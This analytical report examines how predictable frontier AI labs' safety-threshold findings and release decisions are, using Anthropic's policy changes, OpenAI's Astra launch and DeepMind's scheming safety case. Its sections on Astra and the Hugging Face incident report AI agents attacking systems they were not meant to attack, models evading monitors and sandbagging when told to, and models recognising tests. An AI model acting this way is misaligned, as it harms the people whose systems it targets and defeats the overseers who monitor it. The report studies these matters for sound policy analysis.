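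These marks differ from the policy's threshold, which is whether the model can significantly help people with basic training to make and use a weapon. Anthropic also doubts that the DNA test shows whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and treated the model as though it had.

The threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, was harder to judge. Biologists who tested the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 means insight comparable to such a specialist's. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably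 tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

An outsider could take that exercise as evidence that the model replaces scarce expertise. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make mistakes that only experts would catch. It concluded, with "some uncertainty", that the model had not crossed the threshold.

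### Why outsiders lose the trail

Anthropic's early policy relied on tests specified in advance. But the company's most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, so in October 2024 Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a general argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. The change may well have made the findings more accurate, but outsiders can't predict a model's score on a test that the company hasn't chosen yet.

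Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can't distinguish a model that gets nearly everything right from a much better one. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets. Even a forecaster who had known the score might have predicted that Anthropic would find the threshold reached.

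Anthropic may also discuss a threshold only briefly once it has the required safeguards in place, since deciding whether a model has crossed it no longer changes what the company does. This saves the company work but gives outsiders fewer reasoned findings to learn from.

### Findings made as a precaution

Several of the most important findings have taken the form "we cannot rule it out". What follows from such a finding depends on what the company has to prove. Suppose there is a probability *a* that a company can show its model is above a threshold, and a probability *n* that it can't show either that the model is above or that it is below. If the company does exactly what its policy requires:

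P(stronger safeguards) = *a* + *n*, when it must show that the model is below the threshold

P(stronger safeguards) = *a*, when it must show that the model is above

With *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.5, the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.1. Knowing which rule applies could therefore help a forecaster more than knowing several test scores.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the stricter rule. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Anthropic warned that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long period, even while models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

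Anthropic applied this rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model knew more about weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

A careful reader could have predicted that Anthropic would apply ASL-3 protections. Three months earlier, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written that its next model might well need them, and under its policy, doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold was clearly enough to require them. On 14 May, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. This was a late hint, since the change was more urgent if the company expected to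 use the standard soon.

OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. It had written in February that its models were close to having this ability, and in June that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. Readers could infer from these statements that a High finding was likely, but not which launch would bring it. Someone who expected it with GPT-5, the next flagship model, would have predicted it three weeks too late. OpenAI's framework was less useful for prediction than Anthropic's policy because it leaves the finding to the Safety Advisory Group's overall judgment.

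OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was again a precaution, as the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. Outsiders could see from published scores that results in OpenAI's hacking competitions had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. But it released another coding model that month without a High finding, so a reader who expected one at the next launch would have been too early. OpenAI later applied the same precautionary reasoning at the Critical level, when it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

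Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent came on 1 August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning, had reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company took precautions while it continued testing. Google DeepMind doesn't publish the figures behind its alert thresholds, so even an outsider with the model's scores could not have worked out that it had reached one. Knowing that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made precautionary findings about biology in the previous eleven weeks would have helped an outsider more.

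So outsiders had some public warning in all four cases, usually from a company's recent statements. But warnings are easy to find after the event, and a fair test would also count those that no event followed. For example, Anthropic wrote in two successive system cards that crossing its automated research threshold was getting harder to rule out, but it has not found that any model has crossed it.

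### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth in effective computing power. To rule out both, the company only had to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. In a pilot report on sabotage that October, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed its research threshold.

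Later models became too capable for the tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's finding in its February 2026 Risk Report that its models had not crossed the threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, so few that a few changed answers could have noticeably altered the result. METR agreed with the finding but judged the evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report's section on automated R&D, one of the version it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends that readers use the first.

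By then, Anthropic had begun to reword the threshold, starting on 2 April with a revision to how it would apply the definition. It described that month's amendments as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold to better reflect what it had intended. The July revision settled how the threshold treats steady progress that would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, with AI speeding research up about as much as other factors slowed it down. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

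A model crosses the current threshold if it meets either of two tests. One of them, replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, is far more demanding than the old standard of replacing one entry-level researcher.

The acceleration test requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Because improvements multiply, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If Anthropic expected a ninefold yearly gain in effective computing power but its fastest earlier pace had been twelvefold, it would have to see a 144-fold gain rather than an 81-fold one. A doubling explained by extra staff or computing power instead of automation would not count.

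Outsiders can estimate the pace of progress from public benchmarks, but nobody can observe how fast it would have been without AI. Reports from staff that they work twice as fast don't show how much AI has sped up progress because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The burden of proof has changed too. Version 2.2 treated a threshold as crossed if Anthropic couldn't show otherwise. The current research threshold applies "if we determine" that one of the tests is met, so doubt alone doesn't have to trigger it. In the earlier notation, the forecast falls from *a* + *n* to *a*. Anthropic's warnings about this threshold are therefore weaker evidence of a coming finding than its warning before Opus 4 was.

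### The August 2026 Risk Report

The August 2026 Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July, one week after the latest rewording. Anthropic found that neither test was met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the models assessed included "Model 2", an internal system that appears stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

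Anthropic now has a benchmark, CoBench, for the replacement test. It tests whether models can find the root cause of problems that arose in the company's own work and that staff have since solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Forecasters can therefore track a published score, although the two Mythos results show that it doesn't rise steadily. A score of 85% also wouldn't automatically mean that the threshold had been crossed.

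For the acceleration test, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also tracks a combined index of its models' test results, on which the Opus models followed the existing trend and Mythos was several months ahead of it. The company believes AI assistance did not cause the jump. This matters because even a doubling would not meet the test without a plausible link to automation.

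Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of the outcome it fears most, a self-reinforcing process that increases effective computing power between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. Anthropic could therefore find that the threshold had been crossed without believing that this process had begun.

The report also raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change depended on events that happened after Anthropic wrote the policy, so nobody could have forecast it from the policy alone.

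The rewording of the novel weapons threshold had more effect on Anthropic's finding. Until May 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition. A forecaster using the old text could have judged the models correctly and still predicted the wrong finding.

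Mowshowitz has stopped taking the thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the model had crossed it if the model is technically below but obviously dangerous. The second prediction fits Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic restricted the model's help with sensitive biology research despite finding it below the novel-weapons threshold. The rewordings of the thresholds are compatible with the first prediction, but Anthropic has not said that any model crossed the earlier versions. Forecasters who accept his view should pay most attention to how dangerous the company thinks the model is.

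Outside review could make these findings easier to predict by showing how an independent expert interprets the same evidence. But Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is heavily redacted. A full review is therefore not required when the finding is that no model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, but had not done so for the August report.

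On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, saying that there had been no sustained doubling and that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Anyone who had read the August report could have predicted Anthropic's conclusion with some confidence.

### A safety case with an unknown role

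In 2025, Google DeepMind published a detailed safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was below a dangerous level of ability at scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

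*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people, who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They found the safety case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But even after reading DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

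A forecaster needs to know whether the safety case informed the release or was only research. If it informed the release, a later model that did much better on the stealth tests would be more likely to face a delay or new safeguards. Otherwise, the same result might make no difference.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a privileged system made a mistake that ordinary controls failed to stop, and no deception was involved. These cases suggest that a model could cause severe harm with less stealth than Google DeepMind tested for, though they don't show that Gemini could scheme successfully.

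It is also unclear how long the finding should last. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model does not reach an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the corresponding danger threshold. The reviewers note that developers are trying to improve some of the relevant abilities, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Forecasters could then have looked for that behaviour in the next model. The reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind, which may have answered some of these questions internally.

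## Deciding whether safeguards are enough: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

Once a company finds that a model has or may have crossed a threshold, it has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. In the simplified launch formula, *t* is then 1, so the chance of launching on schedule is *s*. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 shows how hard *s* is to estimate from a policy, even when the company explains itself publicly at every stage.

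### How a company can justify a release

Safety engineers in other industries normally decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the usual sequence. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and keeps reducing them until they are acceptable. If *R* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and *A* is the most the organisation will accept, the decision follows directly:

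release if *R* ≤ *A*

An outsider who knew both numbers could forecast the decision almost perfectly. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no acceptable probability for such harm. It only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves *A* to the company's judgment. Ziosi and colleagues write that safety practices in frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

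A company that can't put a number on *R* can still make a safety case. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Once OpenAI had found that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious harm, so it argued from controls and trustworthiness instead.

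### From warning to release

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening security in its research systems when new test results for Astra came in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. The announcement included no end date for the pause and no test that the safeguards would have to pass.

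Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was still preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model.

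On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

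OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, had reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw when it ran with the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A forecaster who predicted a public release would have been right about the model, but wrong to expect that the release would include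 the abilities that had caused the delay.

### What OpenAI halted, and for how long

OpenAI paused several kinds of work, for different periods:

| Work | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused | Two weeks |
| Internal Astra work below the stricter security standard | Paused from 7 August | Until each project complied; many had not by 18 August |
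| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back | Until 28 August; start of the hold not announced |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra training and tests that met the stricter standard | Continued | No pause |

The cause of the two-week pause is less clear than early coverage suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI had cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons to slow down. On 1 September, however, it described the pause as a response to the incident and said it had used the time to secure its training systems.

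Someone who used the framework to predict a training pause could have been right because of a security breach that the framework did not help them foresee. The 7 August restrictions on Astra work are better evidence that the policy affected OpenAI's conduct, because the company tied them directly to the Critical finding.

### The missing Critical standard

The framework's halt clause requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified a Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI had not published one by 7 August. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap in 2025, and the same version of the framework was still in force. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company released Astra under the old version.

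OpenAI came closest to publishing a standard for release on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient. It wrote that the safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model might take without being asked. It did not specify how often a skilled attacker would have to succeed, or how much damage the model would have to do before the monitoring stopped it, for the safeguards to fall short of these goals.

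Read strictly, the clause required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra on 7 August, and OpenAI did not. But the clause requires OpenAI only to specify a standard, not to publish it, and the company announced stricter controls on the same day as its warning. It may have regarded those controls as the standard, or decided that the clause did not fully apply while the finding was preliminary. By 18 August it was referring to a "new security bar" for Astra work, but outsiders don't know when it settled the details or whether it considered them a complete Critical standard. They therefore can't tell whether OpenAI followed the clause. They also couldn't have used it to predict how long the pause would last, because OpenAI could have ended a halt within hours by adopting an internal standard.

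### Who approved the release

According to the system card, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. The card's account of the approval does not include the group's recommendation or the name of the person who made the final decision. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

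Both the group and the leadership used an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary, leaving out details that could help attackers, so outsiders know that the report informed the decision but can't read the full argument. With Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, outsiders could read the argument but could not tell whether it had affected the release.

### OpenAI's case for release

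OpenAI's argument about misuse relies on several layers of protection. The model refuses harmful requests, and automated filters check what gets through. The company can restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get round refusals on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data, so memorising known attacks doesn't fully explain the result.

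Refusals would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Suppose the filters stopped 95% of the attempts that got past the refusals. That would reduce the chance of a success in ten attempts to about 4%, but over 100 attempts the chance would be about 35%. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once will often work again. The same trick may also defeat both layers. On the other hand, OpenAI may ban the attacker long before the hundredth attempt, and one harmful answer is still far from a successful attack on a power grid. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on all these quantities, and outsiders know only a few of them.

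OpenAI also tested the layers together. One part of its automated search for weaknesses used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. The search found new ways to get help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms with more information than ordinary users then looked for serious ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

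To show that Astra would not cause harm by itself, OpenAI recreated some of the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour was flagged for serious problems about half as often as Sol's.

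Even if a model shows zero failures in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about 1%, even if real use were exactly like the tests. For this reason, OpenAI added a second layer, a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

Besides having reasons to think the model safe, OpenAI saw a benefit in releasing it. It argued in August that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. It expected the safeguards at launch to interrupt legitimate work more often than it ultimately wanted, and accepted this in return for more protection.

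### Objections to the launch

In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the word "sufficiently" as vague. Sufficiently minimising the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous ability, it argued, so the phrase hardly distinguishes one level from another. OpenAI later used nearly the same words for Astra that the framework uses for less dangerous High models. Astra's safeguards were stronger in practice, but readers could not have worked out from the framework how much stronger they had to be.

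The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) complained that each AI company measures danger "with its own ruler" and concludes that its ruler is right. It also suggested that a Critical rating also serves as advertising, because powerful products attract customers. In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) presented the release as going ahead despite the company's own warning, after years of research and "big bets".

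The first complaint is fair about the final judgment, since OpenAI set the test, assessed the evidence and stood to profit from the launch. But OpenAI also drew on outside testing. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, reported that Astra had broken through the defences of a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a High rating and avoid the stricter requirements. It chose the Critical rating instead, which is some evidence that it did not simply pick the most convenient finding, though the rating may also have helped its marketing.

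The strongest evidence against the safeguards comes from OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), which disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Some of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on tests and hide the fact, the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if the model ever tried it.

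OpenAI answered that Astra had evaded the monitors mostly when instructed to, and that it broke security rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests. Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in some settings, and caught every successful attack on the decoy systems. These points are reasonable, but the argument depends heavily on Astra's good behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In a simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

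The UK government's AI Security Institute also concluded before the launch that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no overall judgment about whether monitoring would work. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain more fully how the decoy test related to Astra's training. OpenAI added that finding no failures in the tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere.

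On 16 November, more than ten weeks after the decision to release Astra, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more independent scrutiny of its models. Four outside organisations, including METR, would evaluate the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work came too late to inform the Astra decision, but it could make the next one easier to forecast, especially if the organisations publish where they disagree with OpenAI.

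### What a reader could have forecast on 7 August

Some of the answers were already public by the end of 7 August, so a fair test would have asked forecasters those questions before the announcement.

| Question | Best available evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI pause work on Astra? | The framework's halt clause, then the announcement | It paused some of the work |
| Will it strengthen the safeguards? | The framework requires safeguards at the Critical level | Yes |
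| Will it restrict access to the hacking abilities? | The framework accepts restricted access as a safeguard | Yes |
| How long will the pause last? | None in the framework | Different periods for different work |
| What will count as "sufficient"? | None beyond the phrase itself | Two broad goals and an internal judgment |
| Will the public get the model within a month? | OpenAI's statements and past conduct | Yes, with restrictions |

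A reader of the framework could have forecast the first three outcomes with some confidence, assuming that OpenAI would find the model Critical or treat it as such. The last three were much harder to forecast. For the release, the company's record was a better guide than the halt clause. In its warning, OpenAI wrote that it was "applying the same principle" as in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. About a month after that earlier warning, it had launched its first High system with stronger safeguards. The Astra announcement also mentioned deploying such models "responsibly and broadly", which suggested that OpenAI did not plan to keep this one in-house permanently.

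Reading the halt clause could have made a forecast worse. Suppose one person knew only OpenAI's record and gave a 50% chance that the public would be able to use Astra by 7 September. Another also read the framework, took the halt literally, and said 20%. Their Brier scores would have been 0.25 and 0.64, a policy gain of −0.39. A more careful reader would have noticed how easily OpenAI could end the halt and might have stayed near 50%, for a policy gain of about zero.

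The next judgment of this kind should be easier to predict if OpenAI can reuse safeguards it has already judged sufficient, as it did in September with two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI rated both High in cybersecurity and biology, as it had their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and reused those models' safeguards. For a model that resembles an earlier one and gets the same rating, *s* is probably close to 1. It is much less certain for the first model at a new level, or for one that can defeat the safeguards that were sufficient last time.

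## Release decisions that no policy clause required

OpenAI's delay of Astra began with a threshold in its framework. In 2026, Anthropic made two decisions of similar importance that no clause in its policy required. It withheld its Mythos models from the public for months, and later it paused the release of new frontier models. Between those decisions, it cut off Fable 5 three days after launch because of a US government order. A forecast based only on Anthropic's policy would probably have missed all three.

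### Why the public had to wait for Mythos

Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. In the system card, it attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. Only a small group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The group later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, to the public.

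Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. But its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Under version 3.3, which was in force at the June launch, Anthropic assessed the new model for weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research. It covered hacking in a separate chapter of the system card.

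The April system card stated that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Readers drew opposite conclusions from this in an online discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. One was that the policy had failed because it did not stop the release of a model that the company itself thought too dangerous. The other was that the policy deals with other dangers, and that Anthropic had sensibly handled a specific threat outside it. On either view, the policy gave a forecaster no reason to expect a restricted release.

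By June, Anthropic had built new classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. In early use, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards.

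A careful reader could have predicted the release from Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, though not from the policy. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. This resembled a release clause, with a trigger and a required response, but it had no date and no measure of "reliably".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the delay at four months, counting from February, when the company first had Mythos-class models. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). Four months probably overstates the effect of caution, since Anthropic would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway. A shortage of computing power may also have made a wide launch less attractive. Even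 in June, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had more capacity. That doesn't show that capacity influenced the decision in April, but outsiders can't tell from the length of the delay how much was due to caution and how much to capacity.

Anthropic also restricted the model's help with biology despite placing it below the novel-weapons threshold, as it later did with Mythos 5.1. It restricted the earlier model because it thought that model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Another new classifier limited the model's help with building frontier AI models, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker.

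### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced several measures at once:

| Activity | What Anthropic did | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it | Until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it | During further testing and work on monitoring and controls |
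| Pretraining of the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks, longer if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
| Use of a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research | Introduced a waiting period | 14 days, as a trial |

Only the first two measures are deployment decisions. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) report. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly applied the delay to the release. If a forecasting question had asked whether Anthropic would delay a release by at least six weeks, organisers who relied on that article could have resolved it wrongly.

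Johnson quotes Amodei's statement about the release, which said that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. This had delayed some launches. The passage includes no start date for the pause and no model names, so an outsider can't tell whether the pause had delayed Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November, or began after their release.

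Amodei described the measures as first steps towards following the AI legislation he proposed in the same essay. He wrote that the pretraining delay was meant to hold Anthropic to "a higher standard of safety" and was not a response to any particular incident. In the closest passage of its policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that its appendix on competitors doesn't cover. A reader could have inferred from this that a pause was possible, but not that one was likely in November.

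The policy's clause on non-novel weapons does not seem to explain the release pause, because Amodei wrote about a standard that rises with a model's capabilities, and the clause only requires Anthropic to keep its existing filters at least as strong as they are. The clause could have required a delay if the classifiers had worked less well on the new models.

Anthropic may also have been getting closer to its policy's automated research threshold. Earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely thanks to AI. The threshold also involves a doubling, but it is measured against progress made without significant help from AI, not against the previous year's pace. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay, not a finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

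Public pressure may have influenced the decision. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an $81 billion offering. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These events gave outsiders some reason to expect a gesture towards safety, but did not indicate what form it would take.

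The commercial cost of the announcement is uncertain. Delaying a model can reduce revenue and let rivals catch up, but Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed to the rise. Still, the pause is weaker evidence of a costly commitment than it would be if the announcement had clearly lowered the share price.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

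Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and its own employees. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

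The order did not prohibit access for Americans, but Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even an outsider who had seen the order would have needed to know this to predict that American customers would lose access too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
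| 12 June | Commerce sends the order, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 was therefore offline for nearly 19 days, about six times as long as it had been available.

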